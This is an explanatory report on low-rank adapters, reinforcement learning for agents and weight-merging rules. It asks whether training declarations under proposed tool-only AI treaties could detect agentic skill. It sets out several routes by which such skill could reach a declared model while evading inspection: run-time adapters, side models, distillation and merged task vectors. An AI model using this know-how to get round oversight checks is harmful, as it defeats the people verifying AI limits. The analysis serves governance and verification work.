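# Agentic skill from adapters and merged weights, and whether training declarations can see it

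## What are adapters, merged weights and training declarations?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) generally train a large general-purpose model first, then add skills in later, usually smaller rounds of training. A later round can produce either a changed copy of the whole model or an adapter, which is a small file of extra numbers used together with the original model. Developers can then combine either one with other models using fairly simple arithmetic. One skill they add in this way is agentic skill, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps by choosing actions, using tools and reacting to results.

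The practice matters for proposals to permit AI tools but not general autonomous agents. An inspector enforcing such a rule might rely on training declarations, in which developers state what data, methods and computing power went into a model. A declaration of one training run might not record a skill that someone trained separately and added afterwards, depending on how the skill was added.

### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

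A language model consists of a fixed layout of arithmetic operations and a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what those operations produce. Large models have billions or trillions of weights, most of them arranged in tables called matrices. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model scores better on some measure. People don't write the weights by hand, and they can't reliably tell what the model will do by inspecting them.

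In pretraining, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's weights until it predicts well how each passage continues. The result can serve as a base model, the common starting point for later training or merging. Any later training that starts from those weights is fine-tuning. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, distinguishes two kinds. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model worked examples to imitate, typically prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

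### What makes reinforcement learning agentic

For several years, reinforcement learning on language models mostly meant scoring a single response to a prompt. Agentic reinforcement learning replaces the single response with an episode, in which the model takes many steps in an environment and receives a reward for the outcome.

Suppose a user wants a trip to Lisbon: arrive by noon on 12 May, stay two nights, spend at most €600. The model checks the calendar app and finds a meeting that runs into the evening of the 11th, so it has to fly on the morning of the 12th. It searches the airline's app and reserves a seat for €310. The hotel app then shows nothing below €340 for the two nights, which breaks the budget. The model cancels the reservation, takes an earlier flight at €240, books the room and pays. At the end a program compares the airline's and the hotel's records with the request and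 returns 1 if everything is right and 0 if anything is wrong. (In training, the apps would normally be simulated copies.)

Zhang and colleagues describe such episodes as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step t the world is in a state s_t, here the full contents of all the apps. The model sees only an observation o_t, such as the list of flights that its last search returned. It then takes an action a_t, either a message or a tool call, and the world moves to a new state. Some actions only gather information, while others, such as the reservation, change things. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the expected value of

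Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t), summed over the steps t = 0 to T − 1,

where R is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Single-response training is the special case T = 1.

The reward arrives only at the end, after dozens of actions, so it is hard to tell which of them helped. A basic algorithm handles this crudely, by giving every action in an attempt the same weight. Suppose the model attempts the Lisbon booking eight times and succeeds three times, for an average reward of 0.375. The algorithm pushes up the probability of every action in the three successful attempts, with weight 0.625, and pushes down the probability of every action in the five failures, with weight 0.375. A clumsy step in a successful attempt is reinforced along with the good ones, but over thousands of episodes the actions that help, such as checking the budget before paying,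 are pushed up more than down.

Published training systems follow this pattern closely. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the environment returns a single outcome reward between 0 and 1 after the last turn, and in *ProgAgent* (2026), a program gives a pass or fail. Developers can also give part of the reward during the task, for instance when the agent finds a flight that fits the dates.

### Adapters, rank and task vectors

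Fine-tuning in its plain form may change every weight, so each new skill costs another full copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which has since become the standard approach to fine-tuning large models, according to Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*. For each weight matrix W that the developer chooses to adapt, the new matrix is

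W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

W has d rows and k columns and stays frozen during training. Training changes only B, which has d rows and r columns, and A, which has r rows and k columns. Their product has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. The constant α sets how strongly the adapter acts. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that dividing α by r keeps the size of the change from depending mainly on r.

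The number r is the adapter's rank, which limits how complex the change to the weights can be. Multiplying an input by A shrinks it to r numbers, and multiplying those by B expands them again. At rank 16, the adapter can respond to only 16 features of the layer's input and can push the output in only 16 directions, however large W is.

A low-rank adapter has far fewer weights than the matrix it modifies. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16,777,216 weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds (4,096 + 4,096) × 16 = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights. This cut the file that stores a newly trained skill from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

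An inspector can't judge how much computing a training run used from the size of the adapter file, because every training step still runs the text through the whole frozen model. Hu and colleagues found that training on GPT-3 was about 25% faster and that the memory it needed fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. However, another paper, by He and colleagues, points out that the extra matrices add arithmetic operations, contrary to what many people assume. On either account, producing a file 10,000 times smaller did not take anywhere near 10,000 times less computing.

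A developer can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the model by computing W′ once and storing the result. The merged model runs as fast as the original, and W′ has the same shape and size as W. Anyone who still has B and A can recover W by subtracting their scaled product from W′.

The same subtraction works for any kind of fine-tuning. The task vector is the weights after training minus the weights before it. If a weight changes from 0.120 to 0.127, its entry in the task vector is 0.007. For an adapter, the task vector is (α/r)BA in each adapted matrix and zero everywhere else, while for a fully fine-tuned copy it may have a nonzero entry for every weight. Merging means combining the weights of several models without further training, usually by arithmetic on their task vectors.

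### The case for tools without agents

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed argument for forbidding agents and keeping everything else. It argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness all at once. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that keeps the intelligence but has very limited means of acting and no goals. This system consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true.

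In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes a different limit. He would bar systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and would have developers build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three or has it only in moderation. He would support this with hard caps on the computing power used to train and run a model. One of his examples of an acceptable system is AlphaGo, which played Go better than any human and did nothing else.

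Aguirre grants that his proposal would delay cures for diseases. Both proposals also face the problem that someone could change a tool after its makers have finished with it. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. They also hold that a model that learns to imitate human writing in ordinary pretraining learns to imitate people with goals, so by their standard a base model could have some agency even without agentic reinforcement learning. Their long-term plan is to train from scratch with a different objective.

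Aguirre's definitions account for later modification. A system counts as strongly autonomous if it performs many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or if it "can easily be made to perform" them. Read literally, this makes the classification of a base model depend partly on how easily agentic skill can be added to it. If an easily trained adapter were enough to turn a question-answering model into a competent agent, that model would arguably be autonomous already. But in *Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in Keep the Future Human, Aguirre also recommends that developers combine components into systems that are general and capable only as a whole, and that people can monitor and control. A rule in his spirit would therefore have to distinguish between kinds of combination rather than treat every combination as a violation.

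### What a training declaration would do

Regulators could enforce a tool-only rule by controlling how a model is trained, instead of inspecting the finished model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say that they would prefer limits based on what a system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Their draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore regulates training. Before any run above 10^22 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic; 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need about a week), the developer must hand over all training code and data and an estimate of the computing involved. Inspectors check the code against a list of approved techniques and must approve the run in writing. The treaty would forbid runs above 10^24 operations,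 with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how an inspector would check a declaration. Under its scheme, developers report model weights, training and usage data, and training code, all under technical protections for trade secrets. The inspector then has to establish that the declared work took place as described and complied with the rules, and that no undeclared large-scale work took place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes testing the accuracy of a declared run directly by repeating parts of it in a data center that both sides trust and checking whether the results match. Aguirre suggests that chips could produce a cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computing that went into a model.

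These schemes are mainly about scale. *The Closing Window* (2026), a more recent plan based on the treaty by Scher and colleagues, also starts from a threshold of computing power. But the same declarations could be used for a tool-only rule. A full declaration of the Lisbon training would include the simulated apps, the loop that feeds each result back to the model, and the program that checks the booking at the end. An inspector could easily distinguish this from ordinary pretraining on web text. The list of approved techniques could exclude agentic reinforcement learning or allow it only for narrow domains.

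At the end of this, the inspector has a declared base model, one whose training the developer has described. That description can remain complete and true while the model in use acquires skills from somewhere else. Aguirre's method of counting computing power is a step toward addressing this, because the total for a fine-tuned model includes the original training as well as the fine-tuning and the preparation of its data. Calculating that total requires knowing the model's lineage, the full record of the models, adapters, training runs and merges that produced it.

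### Ways for a skill to reach a declared base model

Merging changes the declared weights. A developer trains an adapter or a separate copy of the base model as an agent, takes its task vector, and adds that to the base model. The developer may also add task vectors from specialists, which are models or adapters each trained on one domain. The result is a single model of the original size. An inspector who kept a copy of the declared weights would immediately see that the numbers differ, but could not tell from the difference alone where it came from.

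Agentic skill may also move to a model that never went through agentic training. A developer can add the task vector from a trained agent to a different but related model. Another way is distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs, such as transcripts of successful bookings. Distillation is itself a training run and would have its own code and data to declare, but those might contain only text to imitate, with no simulated apps and no reward.

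Attaching an adapter or a side model at run time leaves the declared weights unchanged. An adapter stays in its own file, and the computer adds its contribution while the model runs. Hu and colleagues noted that an operator can swap adapters in and out on the fly. A side model, which has its own weights, supplies the skill through its outputs or decisions, for example by choosing which app to open next while the base model writes the messages. In either case, the base model's weights would match the declared ones exactly, and the agentic skill would show up only in the other files and in the software that connects them.

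## Can agentic skill be learned in a small adapter?

Training a small adapter can greatly improve a model's agentic skill, at least when the base model already completes some of the tasks. In most experiments with reinforcement learning on mathematics, even a rank-1 adapter does about as well as full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. Small adapters are worse at learning a large amount of new material by imitation, and some agents need a lot of this imitation training before reinforcement learning can work.

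### Rank 1 on mathematics

The best-known evidence is Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues published in September 2025. They compared full fine-tuning with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The results of such a comparison depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and a single shared rate would probably leave at least one method badly tuned. The team therefore tried a range of learning rates for every condition and compared the best results. Adapters did best at about ten times the rate that suited full fine-tuning.

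For reinforcement learning, the team first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, rewarding it only for correct final answers. They avoided Qwen models at this stage because those were pretrained on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. On both GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and the harder MATH, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise. The team then trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder set. With the best learning rate for each, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning progressed almost identically. Models trained either way learned to backtrack and check their work.

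Which matrices were adapted mattered more than the rank. Most of a language model's weights are in its MLP matrices, which process each position in the text separately, while the attention matrices carry information between positions. Adapters on the attention matrices alone learned more slowly, even at a similar size. One with 0.25 billion trainable weights did worse than an MLP adapter with 0.24 billion.

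Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work, repeats the central comparison on a smaller model, SmolLM3-3B. Over 500 steps of training on mathematics, the average reward of a rank-1 adapter tracked that of full fine-tuning.

Adapters save much less computing than storage. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning needs about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and N² to work out how the matrix should change. With an adapter of rank r, about 6Nr multiplications replace the last N². Thinking Machines Lab puts the total at slightly more than two-thirds of full fine-tuning. At N = 4,096, it is 67% for both rank 1 and rank 16, so an inspector who knows the base model and the amount of text in a run can estimate the computing without knowing the rank.

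### One bit per attempt

Thinking Machines Lab explains the success of rank 1 by the amount of information in the training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, every word of an example provides information about what the model should write. In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, the model writes the attempt and only the score comes from outside. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit. In the Lisbon example, where three of eight attempts succeed, each score carries 0.95 bits on average. If all eight attempts fail, the scores carry no information, so the model learns nothing.

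The more formal version starts from the update that a single attempt produces, G = S × Adv. S is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that attempt more likely. Adv is the attempt's advantage, its reward minus the group's average. Given the training so far, S depends only on what the model wrote, so it contains no information about the unknown reward function R. It follows that

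I(G; R) ≤ I(S, Adv; R) = I(Adv; R | S) ≤ H(Adv) ≤ log₂ B,

where I is the information that two quantities share, H is entropy (the average information in one value) and B is the number of values that the advantage can take. For two values the limit is one bit, and for eight it is three. The size of the model and the length of the attempt don't enter into it.

In the MATH experiment, the team trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million weights, nearly ten times the number of bits. Other research on synthetic data suggests that a network can store about two bits per weight, which would double that ratio. Schulman and colleagues applied the same count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger reasoning model that learned from 5.3 million attempts, and predicted that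 a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results.

An agentic run need not contain more information by this count. Suppose a developer trains for 400 steps, each with 128 tasks and 16 attempts per task. That makes 819,200 attempts. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit per attempt, so the total is at most 819,200 bits, or 27% of the number of weights in the rank-1 adapter. A score with eight levels would raise the limit to about 2.5 million bits, which the adapter could still hold. Each attempt may involve dozens of actions and tens of thousands of words, but that length doesn't increase how much information a single score at the end can carry.

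This calculation depends on whether the declared batch size counts tasks or attempts. In kalomaze's tests in *RL Learning with LoRA*, a batch size of 4,096 means 512 tasks with eight attempts at each. If the 128 in the example counted attempts instead of tasks, the whole run would contain only 51,200 attempts.

The proof applies less cleanly to agents than the arithmetic does. A mathematical solution comes entirely from the model, but the transcript of the Lisbon booking also contains flight lists and error messages, which come from the same simulated world as the reward. A message that a payment has failed, for example, is evidence about which actions succeed. S may therefore carry some information about the reward, and the strict limit of one bit no longer holds. This kind of training still uses the transcript only in proportion to the score, so the excess over one bit may be small. Schulman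 and colleagues restrict the claim to policy-gradient algorithms, the family described here, and note that an algorithm that also trains the model to predict its observations could learn much more from each episode.

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course report by Gernitis, tested whether rewards that carry more information require higher-rank adapters. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B with three kinds of reward. One scored the final answer, another scored each reasoning step, and a third scored every token by how well it matched a stronger model's preferences. A rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning with all three. With final-answer rewards, rank 1 scored 55.0% and full fine-tuning 55.3%. With per-token rewards, they scored 42.7% and 42.0%. Gernitis concluded that optimization, rather than information, limits adapters.

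That conclusion goes too far, because the runs were short. Each had 100 training steps of 16 attempts, with at most 1,536 tokens per attempt. Even at one bit per token, that is less than 2.5 million bits per run, roughly what a rank-1 adapter on such a model could store. The experiment did show that training can fail for reasons unrelated to capacity. When each step within an attempt was rewarded, the model learned to write more and more steps without ever giving an answer, and accuracy fell to about zero at every rank and with full fine-tuning.

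### Agents trained with adapters

The strongest direct evidence comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. The agent carries out a user's request by writing and running code, and hidden tests check the result. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) used a new algorithm, LOOP, to train a rank-16 adapter on Qwen2.5-32B. The untrained model scored 39.2% on the standard test tasks. The best trained agent scored 71.3%, and the average over three training runs was 66.4%. The best agent beat one built on OpenAI's much larger o1 model by 9 percentage points. The trained agent had learned to read the apps' documentation, make fewer unwarranted assumptions and recover from setbacks.

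The training used little data, at most 48,000 attempts. Each iteration used 240 attempts, six at each of 40 tasks, and Apple's published code sets 200 iterations. A rank-16 adapter covering all the matrices of even an 8-billion-weight model has about 48 million weights, or about a thousand per attempt. To test a trained agent, the code loads the saved adapter onto the original model, whose own weights stay unchanged.

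The AppWorld scores show that a low-rank change can nearly double the score of a model that already completed two tasks in five, though they don't show whether a fully fine-tuned copy would have done better. Others have since used the recipe on smaller models. The AppWorld specialists in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, are rank-16 adapters trained with LOOP on Qwen3-8B. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports that outcome rewards alone raised a 14-billion-weight model's score by more than 50 points, enough to top the AppWorld leaderboard in February 2026. Because AppWorld has a limited pool of tasks, training has to repeat the same ones many times, and the model presumably learns less from later attempts than from the first ones.

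The effect of rank varied more in tests on other tasks. kalomaze, who works on the training library prime-rl, trained a 4-billion-weight model to keep a sorted list of names up to date over several turns of conversation. Rank 1 came close to full fine-tuning. But when the same model was trained to put shuffled steps into a sensible order, ranks 1 and 4 fell clearly behind ranks 16 and 64 over 100 training steps. The gaps were even larger on a mathematics task with a 7-billion-weight model. The small adapters were still improving on the ordering task when training stopped, so they may only have been learning more slowly.

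The adapters' scaling may explain some of that lag. kalomaze multiplied their output by α/√r instead of the usual α/r. With that scaling, according to Thinking Machines Lab's derivation, the first change to the weights grows with √r, so a rank-64 adapter would start with steps eight times as large as a rank-1 adapter's. A fairer test would have tuned the learning rate separately for each rank.

Developers also train tool use into adapters by imitation, without any reward. *Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management* (2025) used rank-64 adapters of about 119 million weights and trained each on 150,000 to 200,000 examples. A run on the main 3-billion-weight model took about four and a half hours on one A6000 graphics processor. That is far below the reporting threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. For coding agents, *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data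 Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning of Code Agents* (2026) examines how to choose the recorded attempts that an adapter learns from.

An agent needs several kinds of behavior, and they may not all fit in one small adapter. If four behaviors each need a rank-16 change to a matrix, their sum can have a rank of up to 64, and a single rank-16 adapter can then only approximate that sum. *Behavior Quotient Learning for Low-Rank Adaptation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes limiting this error by using similarities between the agent's decisions to guide the compression. Other developers train separate adapters, for instance one to select a tool and one to write its arguments. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) found that reasoning and tool use interfere when trained jointly, because the same adapter acts on every token and the updates that improve reasoning point in a different direction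 from those that improve tool use.

### Adapters that fail to learn

On the information argument alone, an unnecessarily large adapter should be wasteful but harmless. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found otherwise when they trained Qwen3-8B on the hardest DeepMath problems. Rank 1 reached 79.3%, slightly above the 77.3% of full fine-tuning in the same comparison. Accuracy was still 73.1% at rank 64, but at rank 128 it was 4.7%. They call this rank collapse. Larger batches made it worse:

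| Rank | Accuracy, batch of 64 attempts | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

Repeating the runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same results for ranks 64 and 256. Accuracy at rank 8 declined partly because the model went through the problems only once, so quadrupling the batch size cut the number of updates from 674 to 168. With the largest batch, rank 8 was still improving when the problems ran out, unlike rank 64, whose accuracy stayed near zero throughout training.

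Kazakov and Javat also measured how many directions each trained adapter used. The average was 4.7 at rank 8, 13.8 at rank 64 and 18.0 at rank 256. Most of the extra capacity therefore went unused, but the failed rank-256 adapter still used more directions than the working rank-64 one, so this number can't explain the collapse by itself. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In its experiments on models of 1 to 3 billion weights, higher-rank adapters drifted further from the original model's behavior, which suggests that a low rank limits this drift. The paper's mathematical bound on the drift covers only a simplified one-layer network, and it grows smoothly with rank, whereas the collapse is sudden.

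Rank collapse is probably caused more by this training recipe than by high rank itself. Kazakov and Javat called the failure irrecoverable in their ICML 2026 abstract, but their later full paper describes a boundary that depends on rank, batch size, learning rate and training length. They used one learning rate for all ranks and acknowledge that tuning it for each rank could move the boundary. Schulman and colleagues did tune it, and saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. The finding is still useful to inspectors because it means a larger adapter file is not a reliable sign of a more capable adapter.

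*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to rank 1. It compared more than twelve kinds of small trainable add-on in reinforcement learning on mathematics. The 1.5-billion-weight model averaged 40.5% before training and 44.9% after full fine-tuning. An ordinary rank-32 LoRA adapter reached 42.5%, and DoRA, a variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, reached 46.6%. A rank-1 adapter scored 40.5%, the same as the untrained model. The paper recommends that developers stop using ordinary LoRA for this kind of training.

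The evidence is too weak to support that advice. Rank 16 scored 43.9%, higher than rank 32, so differences of a point or two may be noise. On a 7-billion-weight model, ordinary LoRA and DoRA scored almost the same, at 54.8% and 55.0%. Yin and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every method, although adapters and full fine-tuning seem to need very different ones. The failure of rank 1 is harder to dismiss, but it conflicts with the results of Schulman, Hugging Face, Gernitis, and Kazakov and Javat. The starting model may matter here because it had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, which left less for reinforcement learning to improve.

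PiSSA, an adapter that starts from the strongest directions in the existing weights, failed much more clearly. Its accuracy fell to 0.2% in the same comparison. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) also found that PiSSA often collapsed at higher learning rates, while ordinary LoRA remained more stable. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning normally changes a model along other directions, so an adapter that concentrates on the strongest ones damages what the model has already learned.

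### When an agent first needs supervised training

Reinforcement learning can't begin if the model never succeeds. When Kazakov and Javat trained Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B on the problems that Qwen3-8B had learned to solve, neither got past 4% with any adapter. The same problem arises with agents. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* leaves out AppWorld's harder test set because it gives smaller models too little signal to train on.

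Developers usually deal with this by first giving the model worked examples to imitate. This changes how much information training supplies, because the model can learn something from every token of an example, typically up to about one bit. In Thinking Machines Lab's supervised experiments, high-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning, but lower-rank ones fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank. They kept learning after that, but learned less from each further example than a fully fine-tuned model did.

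Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, saw this when it trained a model to write clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 started to fall behind at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. Each example had about 1,000 tokens of output, so the set contained up to 30 million bits. On an 8-billion-weight model, two bits per weight would give rank 4 room for about 24 million bits and rank 8 room for 48 million. That would put the limit between ranks 4 and 8, about where Baseten found it, though the exact rank depends on the model's size. Researchers training supervised adapters often choose much higher ranks than reinforcement learning seems to need. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) uses rank 896 for its standard adapter and treats results from the smallest adapter types as underfitting, meaning they have too few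 trainable weights to learn the data.

Some agents go through far more supervised training than this. UI-Venus-1.5, which operates graphical interfaces, had a middle training stage of 10 billion tokens. Memorizing text takes roughly one bit per token, so that stage contains up to 10 billion bits. A rank-256 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.7 billion weights, which can hold about 1.4 billion bits. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because a model needs much less information to learn the general skill than to memorize the text. But a stage of this size resembles pretraining, where Schulman and colleagues say researchers agree that LoRA falls short of full fine-tuning.

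A developer building such an agent would therefore have good reason to train the model's full weights in the large supervised stage and use an adapter only for the final reinforcement learning. The adapter would then depend on skills the base model had already learned. An inspector applying Aguirre's test of how easily a system can be made autonomous would learn more from the data listed in the base model's declaration, such as transcripts of agents using tools, than from the adapter's size.

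## How are separately trained weight changes combined into one model?

Every rule described here combines the task vectors of several agents into one merged task vector and adds it to the base model. The basic arithmetic works on each weight separately. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, points out that a weight's final value therefore depends only on how training changed that weight in each agent, so four weights are enough to show how the rules differ.

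Suppose a developer fine-tunes two copies of a base model. Agent A, which books trips, has the task vector (0.4, 0, 0.3, 0). Agent B, which writes code, has (0, 0.6, −0.1, 0). Training changed the first weight only in A and the second only in B, moved the third in opposite directions, and left the fourth unchanged in both. In the formulas below, θ₀ is the base weights, τ_t is the task vector of agent t, and N is the number of agents.

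### Averaging and task arithmetic

The simplest rule takes the mean of the agents' weights:

θ_merged = (1/N) Σ θ_t = θ₀ + (1/N) Σ τ_t.

For A and B the merged change is (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0). Both agents lose half of the change that only they had made.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, replaced the fixed factor 1/N with an adjustable scale λ:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ Σ τ_t.

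At λ = 1 the merged change is (0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0), and at λ = 1/2 it equals the average again. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by trying several values on held-out data. For image classifiers, adding two task vectors preserved an average of 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy. Subtraction also works. They trained GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

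A scale of 1 can overshoot. If both agents in the example had raised a weight by 0.3, the sum would raise it by 0.6, twice as far as either agent's training took it. With ten agents, the excess could be much larger. Lowering λ fixes this, but because the same λ applies to every change, it also shrinks the changes that didn't overlap.

### Interference and TIES

The third weight shows interference, in which one agent's changes spoil another's. Averaging changes this weight by +0.1, but agent A needed +0.3 and agent B needed a decrease.

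Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, traced interference to two causes. The first is this kind of disagreement in sign, which they found even between two models and more often as they merged more. The second is redundancy: fine-tuning slightly changes many weights that have little effect on the task, and averaging these changes with ones that matter to another agent shrinks the important ones. In their tests on eleven tasks, keeping only the largest 20% of the values in each task vector left average performance about the same.

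TIES (short for "trim, elect sign and merge") deals with both causes in three steps. It first trims each task vector, keeping the largest k% of its entries and setting the rest to zero, which gives τ̂_t. For each weight it then elects a sign,

γ = sign(Σ τ̂_t),

so the direction with the larger total wins. Finally it averages only the entries that have the elected sign:

τ_merged = (1/|S|) Σ τ̂_t, summed over the set S of agents whose entry has sign γ.

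The merged model is θ₀ + λτ_merged. Without trimming, the changes to the third weight in the example sum to 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the elected sign is positive. The merge drops B's change of −0.1 and keeps A's 0.3. For the first weight, B's entry is zero, which has no sign, so A's change stays at 0.4. The resulting τ_merged is (0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0).

Trimming can remove useful changes along with the conflict. If TIES kept only the largest quarter of each vector, which is one weight here, the result would be (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), and A would lose its second-largest change. For developers with no held-out data to tune on, Yadav and colleagues recommend keeping the largest 20% of each vector and setting λ to 1.

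### Random dropping in DARE

DARE ("drop and rescale") prepares task vectors for merging by some other rule. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each entry δ of a task vector to zero with probability p and replace it with δ/(1 − p) otherwise. The expected value of the entry is unchanged, because

p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ.

With task arithmetic as the second step, the merged model is θ₀ + λ Σ τ̃_t, where τ̃_t is the thinned-out vector.

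If p = 0.5, each surviving change doubles. In one random draw, A might keep its first change and lose its third, while B keeps its third and loses its second. The vectors become (0.8, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.2, 0), and their sum is (0.8, 0, −0.2, 0). This is very different from the plain sum of (0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0), but the average over all possible draws equals the plain sum exactly.

The method can work in a real model because each output of a layer sums thousands of inputs, so most of the random errors cancel. If 4,096 inputs contributed equally to the change in an output, dropping 90% of the weight changes would cause a typical error of about 5%, and dropping 99% an error of about 16%. In a trained model, the contributions partly cancel, which makes the relative error larger. Yu and colleagues still removed 90%, and sometimes 99%, of the changes from supervised fine-tuning with little loss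 in performance.

At p = 0.9, two agents' changes both survive at a given weight only 1% of the time, so they rarely collide. But the surviving changes are ten times as large, and under task arithmetic the expected merged vector is the same as without DARE. DARE therefore spreads conflicts out randomly rather than resolving them. It also requires small changes. In the models that Yu and colleagues examined, supervised fine-tuning usually moved weights by less than 0.002, but continued pretraining moved them by about 0.03, and DARE no longer worked.

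### Signal dilution and RAM

Reinforcement learning can change far fewer weights than supervised training does. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, compared three agents that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, counting a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.00001. By this measure, 3.2% of weights had changed in the coding agent, 46.2% in the tool-use agent and 54.3% in the long-document memory agent. Many of the changed weights had changed in only one of the three agents.

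Averaging divides a unique change by N, even though no other agent's change conflicts with it. In the example, this cuts A's first change from 0.4 to 0.2, and with a third agent it would cut it to 0.13. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution. To test whether the loss matters, they added only the unique part of one agent's task vector to the base model. This clearly improved performance in that agent's domain and did almost no harm elsewhere. When they shrank the same changes to a third of their size, performance in that domain fell sharply.

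Their remedy, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), treats a weight according to how many agents changed it:

- If no agent changed it, τ_merged = 0.
- If one agent changed it, τ_merged = τ_t, at full size.
- If several did, τ_merged is the mean of their changes.

For A and B this gives (0.4, 0.6, 0.1, 0).

A variant called RAM+ enlarges the unique changes to compensate for what averaging takes from the shared ones. Let ρ_t be the number of agent t's shared changes divided by the number of its unique ones. RAM+ multiplies the unique changes by

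λ_t = 1 + r × min(ρ_t, 2), with r = 0.1.

Each agent in the example has one shared and one unique change, so ρ = 1 and λ = 1.1, and the result is (0.44, 0.66, 0.1, 0).

The formula keeps an agent's total benefit the same after averaging. If averaging removes a fraction r of the benefit C_shared from the agent's shared changes, then (1 − r)C_shared + λC_unique must equal C_shared + C_unique, which gives λ = 1 + r × C_shared/C_unique. Yuan and colleagues assume that all changed weights matter about equally, so that they can count weights instead of measuring benefits.

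In the example, the RAM+ correction only loosely matches what averaging removes. Averaging cuts A's shared change from 0.3 to 0.1 and reverses B's, while RAM+ adds back only 0.04, on a different weight. So r = 0.1 is better understood as a tuning constant, the best-scoring of the five values tested, than as an estimate of the loss.

The rules give these merged changes side by side, with DARE left out because its result is random:

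| Rule | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| TIES, no trimming | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| RAM | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| RAM+, r = 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.1 | 0 |

### How far dilution applies to the older rules

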